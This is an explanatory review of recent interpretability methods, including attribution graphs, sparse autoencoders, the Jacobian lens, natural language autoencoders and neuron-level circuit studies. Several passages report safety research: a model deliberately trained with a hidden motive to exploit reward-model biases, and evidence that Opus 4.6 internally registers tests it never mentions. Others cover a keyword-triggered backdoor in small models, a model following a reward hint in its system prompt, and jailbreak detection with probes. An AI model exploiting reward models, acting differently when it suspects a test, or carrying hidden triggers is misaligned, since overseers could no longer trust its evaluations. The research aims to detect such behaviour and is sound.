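A case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 gives an idea of what such a graph can do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model received an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it distrusted the tool or misread the output.

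The researchers built a graph with SAE features as nodes. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, before any tool call, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its answer, attention carried both signals forward, and the earlier one was stronger. So the model had computed the sum on its own, and its result outweighed the tool's. The graph takes the attention shares as given, so it doesn't show why the earlier result got more of them.

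Most graphs are less clear than this. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They added that the published examples were the successes, and that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Some researchers have since built similar circuits from raw neurons, without a dictionary.

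### What went wrong with the dictionaries

Features split when an SAE's dictionary is made larger. If the SAE recovered the model's own features, the larger dictionary should keep the same ones and add others. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports a small dictionary with one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, which responded mainly to its letters, to its digits, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Each of these features is sensible, but the method doesn't determine the dictionary size at which splitting should stop.

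The sparsity penalty also distorts features through what researchers call absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with S and another for snakes. On the word "snake", the SAE can activate one fewer feature by including the initial S in the snake feature and leaving the S feature at zero. The S feature then has unexplained exceptions, and a person who relied on its label would be wrong about "snake". Newer designs have reduced this problem.

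The dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns also varies between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features, just 30% were shared between runs. Different dictionaries can each be useful, but it is much harder to maintain that any one of them is the list of features the model uses.

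Smith and colleagues tested the usefulness of SAEs directly on a task outside interpretability, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Some of these prompts contained jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to drop its restrictions. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The main test used another 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and types of harmful-looking but harmless requests that had not appeared in training. They expected SAEs to do well on this test because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up spurious patterns in the training data.

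An ordinary linear probe on the stream separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

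SAEs did help with cleaning the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers fixed this before the comparison, so the SAEs had improved the linear probe as well. Simpler methods may be enough for finding such problems, though. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without SAEs when they looked for accidental correlations and poor-quality data. A post about the same work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat simple baselines even under difficult conditions, where they might have been expected to have an advantage.

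Researchers disagree about how much this result shows about SAEs. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable pieces might not produce better classifiers. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, answered that he would have accepted a result slightly behind the linear probe, but that a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. He also said the probing result was only one of several reasons he changed his mind.

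Marks's objection does not apply to one of the measurements. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, with no limit on the number of features. On familiar kinds of prompt, it scored almost as well as the same probe on the real activations. On new kinds, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower when the SAE was trained further on chat. So some of the information about harmful intent was missing from the reconstruction. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction is a fair criticism of SAEs in particular. After these results, DeepMind's team cut back its work on SAEs but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

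### The Jacobian lens

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a dictionary of directions that then need labels. The model's unembedding already provides a labelled direction for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, as if it were the final layer's output. It works well in the last layers but badly in the early ones, where many layers have yet to transform the stream.

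Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects for those layers. Nudge the stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the final stream changes at that token and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these sensitivities, one for each pair of an entry nudged and an entry affected. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it over a thousand prompts, over all positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

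$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and then finish as the model would:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding. The result ranks the whole vocabulary. The top words are those that the activation would, in an average context, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity.

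Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens ranks "spider" highly, though that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Opus 4.5 directly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 near the end.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. They measured how far the stream lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap made the matching new answer the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

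To check whether the "ant" direction simply contains some "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model first computes the animal and then its number of legs.

In other experiments, the researchers found computations that bypass these directions. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then answered as though the passage were French when asked to identify its language or name a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. At any one point only about 25 of the lens's directions were meaningfully active, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the activations. Suppressing the strongest ten at every token had almost no effect on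 simple classification, but the most severe version reduced performance on the multi-step questions to nearly zero. Because of this pattern, the researchers compared the directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a public review that Anthropic invited him to write, Nanda finds the main claim convincing, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read. He and two colleagues repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, averaging over only 25 prompts. Several results held up, including those on misspelled words and on prompts in other languages. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of errors in their setup or because the model is weaker. On the multi-step questions,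 swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. So this control, which is important to Anthropic's paper, has not yet been reproduced on an outside model.

He also points out that the lens finds variables, not algorithms. It can show 21 appearing before 42, but not which parts of the model multiplied by 2. The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

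Some of that noise arises because the averaging counts every position equally, including those with erratic gradients. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also borrows a change to the gradient calculation from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out junk tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the J-lens. On their tests, it surfaced the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. They presented this as an early result, comparable to one shared at a lab meeting.

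### Turning activations into text

A ranked list of tokens still needs interpreting. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, produce sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description of a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to produce the original vector. Both train together to make the rebuilt vector match:

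$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, AV the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. This is the reconstruction loss of an SAE, except that a paragraph of English replaces the list of features. Gradients can't pass through sampled words, so the verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error.

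This loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, some runs drifted into gibberish, but the reconstructor could still recover the vector from it. They now first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and joint training raises that to between 60 and 80%. To check whether the descriptions relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

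The descriptions helped explain the Russian answers. They mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka", the one obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, are biased towards certain behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and it adopts those behaviours. The agent succeeded if it found the motive behind these habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a success rate of 12 to 15% with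 an NLA and no access to the training data, and below 3% without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs led the agent to a feature for chocolate in recipes but not to the motive. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation it was reading.

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a test, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention this. For each transcript, the researchers sampled 50 tokens of the reply and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. For Opus 4.6, they counted 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under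 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. No one can check these numbers against the truth, but they moved in the expected direction. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered them or left them unchanged, and adding a direction for "this is a test" to the stream raised them. Because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary, the percentages are suitable for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often the model takes a situation to be a test.

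The descriptions also contain made-up details. One for a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage on Korean history, the description might name a particular chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Broad statements about the subject are right more often than specific details, and statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens are right more often than those that appear once. Readers can check statements about the text against the text itself, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way, so the researchers treat NLA output as a source of hypotheses and look for confirmation elsewhere. In the case of the rigged tool, the descriptions first suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the attribution graph then supported this.

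Editing a description can also help confirm it. In one case, the model had planned to end a couplet on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse instead, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the stream at the end of the first line. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". So the descriptions do reflect what the model does, though imperfectly. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so it is impractical to apply it to every token of a transcript longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

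### What the inputs leave out

All of these tools start from a run of the model on particular text. An attribution graph describes one prompt, so changing a word requires a new graph. SAEs and the J-lens look more general because their matrices come from a large body of text, but they depend on what that text contained. In earlier work on the model with the hidden motive, SAEs helped an investigator when their training text included the documents that had taught the model about reward models' biases, and failed when it didn't.

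A small experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how narrow an explanation can be. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt implied that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The descriptions of its activations mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited them to mention a penalty instead, the resulting vector made odd answers much more common. This is good evidence about that prompt, but the behaviour changed with the size of the reward and even with small numerical details of the computation, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. An accurate explanation of why the model chose 42 in one run would not have been enough to predict its answer to a slightly different prompt.

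Hidden triggers are harder to find by reading activations. Goworek and colleagues planted a flaw in small language models that made them produce gibberish only after a secret keyword. On any text without the keyword, the activations may look just like those of a model without the flaw, and no lens, dictionary or verbaliser can detect a computation that hasn't taken place. The weights that respond to the keyword are still in the file. This is the main reason some researchers have gone back to the weights and are trying to split them into understandable parts, an approach known as parameter decomposition.

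## Are individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because most had concluded that a model's own neurons were too muddled to interpret. In late 2025 and 2026, several groups challenged that conclusion. If they are right, much of the work of training these tools is unnecessary, and anyone with the weights can study the model's neurons directly.

### A hundred neurons for one verb

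In November 2025 researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, showed that small circuits of neurons can account for some of a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued this in detail in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, comparing neurons with SAE features as the building blocks of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. As a baseline, those circuit studies had used the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and the residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary. When they used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

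Their main test was subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" and not "has". For each of four sentence types they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. Let $m$ be the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they left its neurons alone, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

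$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\varnothing}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\varnothing}}$$

where $m_{\varnothing}$ is the gap that remains when every neuron is at its average. Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit working. The circuit's faithfulness is then 90%. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. A good circuit should leave almost no gap in that case, because otherwise other neurons can do the same job.

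The model has almost 460,000 neurons, so ablating them one at a time to find the circuit would take far too long. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together. For each neuron $v$ they multiply the difference in its activation between the two sentences of a pair by the sensitivity of the gap to that activation:

$$\text{Attr}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The sensitivity is exact only for tiny changes, because the model's functions are curved. An older method, integrated gradients, deals with this by moving the activation from one value to the other in steps and averaging the sensitivities, which took ten backward passes through the model in these experiments. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which takes one. Like an attribution graph, RelP fixes the attention shares and normalisation factors at their values for the given sentence. It also fixes the factor by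 which the activation function scales its input, and halves the sensitivities wherever the model multiplies two signals. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, multiplying each factor by its sensitivity gives 6, for a total of 12, and halving brings the total back to 6.

Arora and colleagues used RelP, which is an approximation, only to choose the neurons, then tested the chosen circuit in the original model. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores in both directions, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. Circuits made from SAE features needed about as many units.

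The researchers tested whether such neurons make sense on a question that Anthropic had studied with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP picked out 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama. Using automatically written descriptions, the researchers chose 23 of them and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

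So a small set of neurons can produce a behaviour, and some have an obvious role. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons because their descriptions were particularly meaningful, and 234 others also mattered to the answer. Even for subject-verb agreement, when they restricted the connections between neurons as well as the neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They wrote that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

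### The neuron for cats and cars

Arora and colleagues showed that neurons are a compact basis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the much larger claim that most neurons can be understood one by one. Cammarata had helped establish the view he now rejects. In 2020 he, Olah and others published *Zoom In*, which described a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

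Cammarata went back to the images that activated this neuron, looked for a single feature they might share, and concluded that it detects V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support the new description because nobody had used them to come up with it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

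*Zoom In* had also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a different circuit that does show a feature being stored and retrieved this way.

He offers a different explanation for neurons with several meanings, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. If superposition were the cause, the meanings would share a neuron because they rarely occur together, and a different training run could have grouped them differently. Researchers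 would then need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the meanings before studying them. They can study the neuron as it is if its meanings grew out of one another.

His best evidence comes from retraining image models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements since developed to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small networks the concepts became coarser, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. The toy models of superposition suggest that a network short of space will instead store unrelated concepts together. His result is hard to reconcile with the idea that superposition is the main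 reason neurons are difficult to interpret, at least in image models.

For language models, he relies on an audit he calls preliminary. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, though many also have minor uses that grew out of it. About 7% do two related things, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models up to the size of Kimi K3.

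A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The distinction matters because neurons in most current models are gated, which means that each one computes two weighted sums of the stream, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after passing the first through a nonlinear function:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

With $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the neuron's activation is about 5.3. With $g = 2$ and $u = -3$, it is about −5.3, so the neuron adds the same output vector with its sign reversed. Positive and negative activations can occur on different kinds of text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that large positive activations depend mainly on the sum of the neuron's two input directions, and large negative ones on their difference.

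### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used one language model to explain another. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then scored each explanation by trying to predict the neuron's activations from it, much as researchers now score the labels of SAE features. Most explanations scored poorly. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

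The 1.7% and 90% figures for readable neurons are not directly comparable, although many people read Cammarata's essay as showing a rise from one to the other. They describe different models and different units. The recent audit counts the positive and negative sides of a gated neuron as separate poles, so a neuron that responds to Colorado on one side and cooking on the other would count as two poles with one job each. In 2023 an explanation had to predict numerical activations, whereas the recent audit checks whether a pole has one main job and allows for offshoots. The investigator used in 2023, GPT-4, is also much weaker than the models available in 2026. The blogger thezvi, who collected reactions to the essay, called the work good and important but also said the two figures were not directly comparable.

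The closest thing to a direct comparison is Cammarata's figure for GPT-2 XL itself. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. Since the model is the same, the difference between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools and a looser standard, though the figure doesn't show how much comes from each. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference.

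Even the best labels from 2023 were less reliable than their scores suggested. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the highest scores. The neurons activated on 64% of the test phrases that matched their labels, and only half of the phrases that activated them matched. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. They also replaced a neuron's activation with its value on another input to test whether the model's answer changed as the label implied. They found no evidence that the labelled neurons had this causal effect.

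They gave an example of a wrong label that can get a perfect score. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the scoring used only five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the random five will expose the mistake about 0.5% of the time.

### Neurons in disguise

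Shabalin, an Anthropic fellow, and Piotrowski, who works at Anthropic, examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared the directions each feature reads from and writes to with those of individual neurons, and found that many features were near copies of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58 to 83% of all feature activations, though they made up a much smaller share of the features. In the early layers they were rare.

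The copies were also the most dependable part of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, differing only in their random starting weights. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred in both runs, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. The layer has 20,480 neuron poles. Features that were not copies did little to help the transcoders match how the real MLP responds to small changes in its input. In one training setup, many of them had hardly moved from their random starting directions, which is a reason to doubt that they are the model's own concepts.

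They also tried using the neurons directly as a replacement for the MLP. For each token, they kept only the strongest activations in a layer and passed them through one small, trained correction matrix. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, although this method reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

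Transcoders did better than single neurons on rare, specific concepts. On 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in about 76% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case of real polysemanticity that a transcoder resolved. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons in one layer, each of which also had unrelated uses. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features that did mean red. They doubt that learned dictionaries can generally untangle superposition within a layer, but would not discard them.

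### Predicting what a neuron will do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, came out on 10 November, with Cammarata among its authors. It studies the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and sets out three ways neurons could have turned out to be hopeless to interpret. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to text too varied for any short description to cover, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

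To test how many activations matter, they first ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts for every token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that increase would lower the probability it typically gives to the right token by about 6%. The model therefore relies mostly on its strongest activations, which are also the ones people find easiest to describe.

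To describe a neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped its strong activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare tornado mode. With this method, researchers can ask whether two uses of a neuron work differently inside the model, instead of whether they look related to a human reader. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

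AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that saw only the description distinguished passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Ablating the neuron raises the loss, and in the range of strong activations, substituting the simulated values recovered 73% of what the best possible replacement would recover. Finally, models could use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

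The 95% is less impressive than it looks because, as Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2023, random text seldom contains near misses. The description "Colorado" would pass easily even if the neuron ignored half the ways of mentioning Colorado or also responded to Utah. The simulation test is much more informative, because a description that is too broad or too narrow puts the wrong values into the model, and this affects the loss. A recovery of 73% is far higher than the labels of 2023 gave reason to expect, but it leaves more than a quarter of the restorable effect unexplained.

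### What counts as one job?

According to posts that thezvi collected, some OpenAI employees called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while several interpretability researchers thought it was fine but no breakthrough. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but thought it did little to change the overall outlook for the field, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. He thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

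One of Cammarata's own examples shows the looseness. The neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. One person could call that a single concept, and another a mixture of shopping, pride and comparison. With enough freedom in the wording, almost any collection of texts has something in common. Huang and colleagues had the same worry about natural-language labels in general. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves open whether 2000 and 2003 count.

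Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one meaning, for instance whether the same idiom in two languages does. He thinks this matters less than why several meanings share a neuron, and he would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one unit with a few grouped uses. He also thinks that many apparent mixtures come from poor tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things until he saw that it was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of encoded web addresses, which contained "pr" words once he decoded them.

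These are good reasons to look harder before calling a neuron polysemantic, but they can't show how many neurons have one job, because an investigator who expects to find a common theme will keep looking until one turns up. Predictions on new text are a better check, and Tigges and colleagues improved on the essay in this respect. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) says it will run its own labelling study to test the 90% claim.

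### Do the weak activations matter?

Cammarata's estimate mainly concerns strong activations. He reports that a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and that the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In his experience, weak activations add related subjects and seldom make a neuron unintelligible. Among the neurons he has examined most closely, he estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, though he notes that the samples were small.

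Shabalin and Piotrowski got a less favourable result with an automated test of whether a judge can tell one unit's activating passages from those of others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but clearly worse when it sampled from the full range. A neuron's weaker activations often fell into several groups that each made sense separately, roughly as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

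Whether this is a problem depends on how much the model relies on weak activations, and evidence from a single model may mislead here. On 28 November inneratom-ai published measurements of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token when the rest were set to zero. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

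| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

All of these are dense models, which use every neuron on every token, and they needed a much larger share than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference comes from Goodfire's choice of model. Besides the experts it selects for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert in the count, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit,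 which is still a smaller share than any of the Gemma 3 models needed.

The group also questioned why expert neurons look so selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons responded to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent to their expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed, so the criticism may not apply there.

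The 286,000 neurons for one token are compatible with the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement, because a choice between two words can depend on far fewer neurons than a whole prediction. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make the difference between "is" and "are", and left all the others at their average activations, where they could still do everything that the two sentences have in common. The later study switched the other neurons off completely, and the remaining ones had to predict whatever came next in ordinary text.

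### From labels to behaviour

Even if every label were correct, the labels might not explain what the model does. OpenAI's researchers noted in 2023 that a neuron that responds to full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. A description of the texts that activate it would be the same in both cases. Tigges and colleagues address this by including the later neurons that use a neuron's output, which is an advance on labels that describe only the input.

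Nanda is concerned about what neurons do in combination. He told Hindustan Times that it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The Russian word for "red" is a small real case. None of the three neurons that Gemma 3 4B used for it meant red by itself, so a reader with an accurate label for each would still have had to work out what they meant together. The simulation test doesn't settle whether labels for single neurons can explain such combinations, because it restores one neuron at a time while the rest of the model keeps its true activations.

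Cammarata argues that understanding accumulates, as in a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each solved piece limits what its neighbours can be. He expects larger models to be easier in one respect, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. On this view, mapping the whole network may be simpler than searching unlabelled neurons for something as vague as "deception". He calls the strongest version of the argument, that neurons and their connections might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

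The crossword comparison depends on the pieces constraining one another enough, and the difficulty is the number of pieces. Gemma 3 27B needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, so a hundred-token answer would involve nearly 29 million activations. No person could read that many, even with a perfect label on each. Arora and colleagues think the next step is to group neurons automatically and describe the groups, and Shabalin and Piotrowski hope that similar groupings of neurons across layers will help.

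## Can the weights themselves be split into parts that people understand?

Accurate labels for every neuron would still leave out much of a model, because neurons exist only in the MLP layers and the attention layers have no comparable unit. Attribution graphs also leave attention partly unexplained, because they take the attention shares as given. The results of all these methods also depend on which texts researchers choose to run, while the weights stay the same for every text.

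Some researchers try to make the weights understandable by splitting a finished model's weight matrices into simpler pieces, a method called parameter decomposition. Others train a new model under constraints that keep its weights readable, and accept that it will be less capable.

### One matrix as a sum of parts

The simplest kind of piece is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers $u$ multiplied by a row of numbers $v^\top$. Applied to an activation vector $x$, it gives $u\,(v \cdot x)$. It reads how far $x$ lies along the direction $v$, and writes that amount of the direction $u$. Here is a 2-by-2 matrix as a sum of two such parts:

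$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

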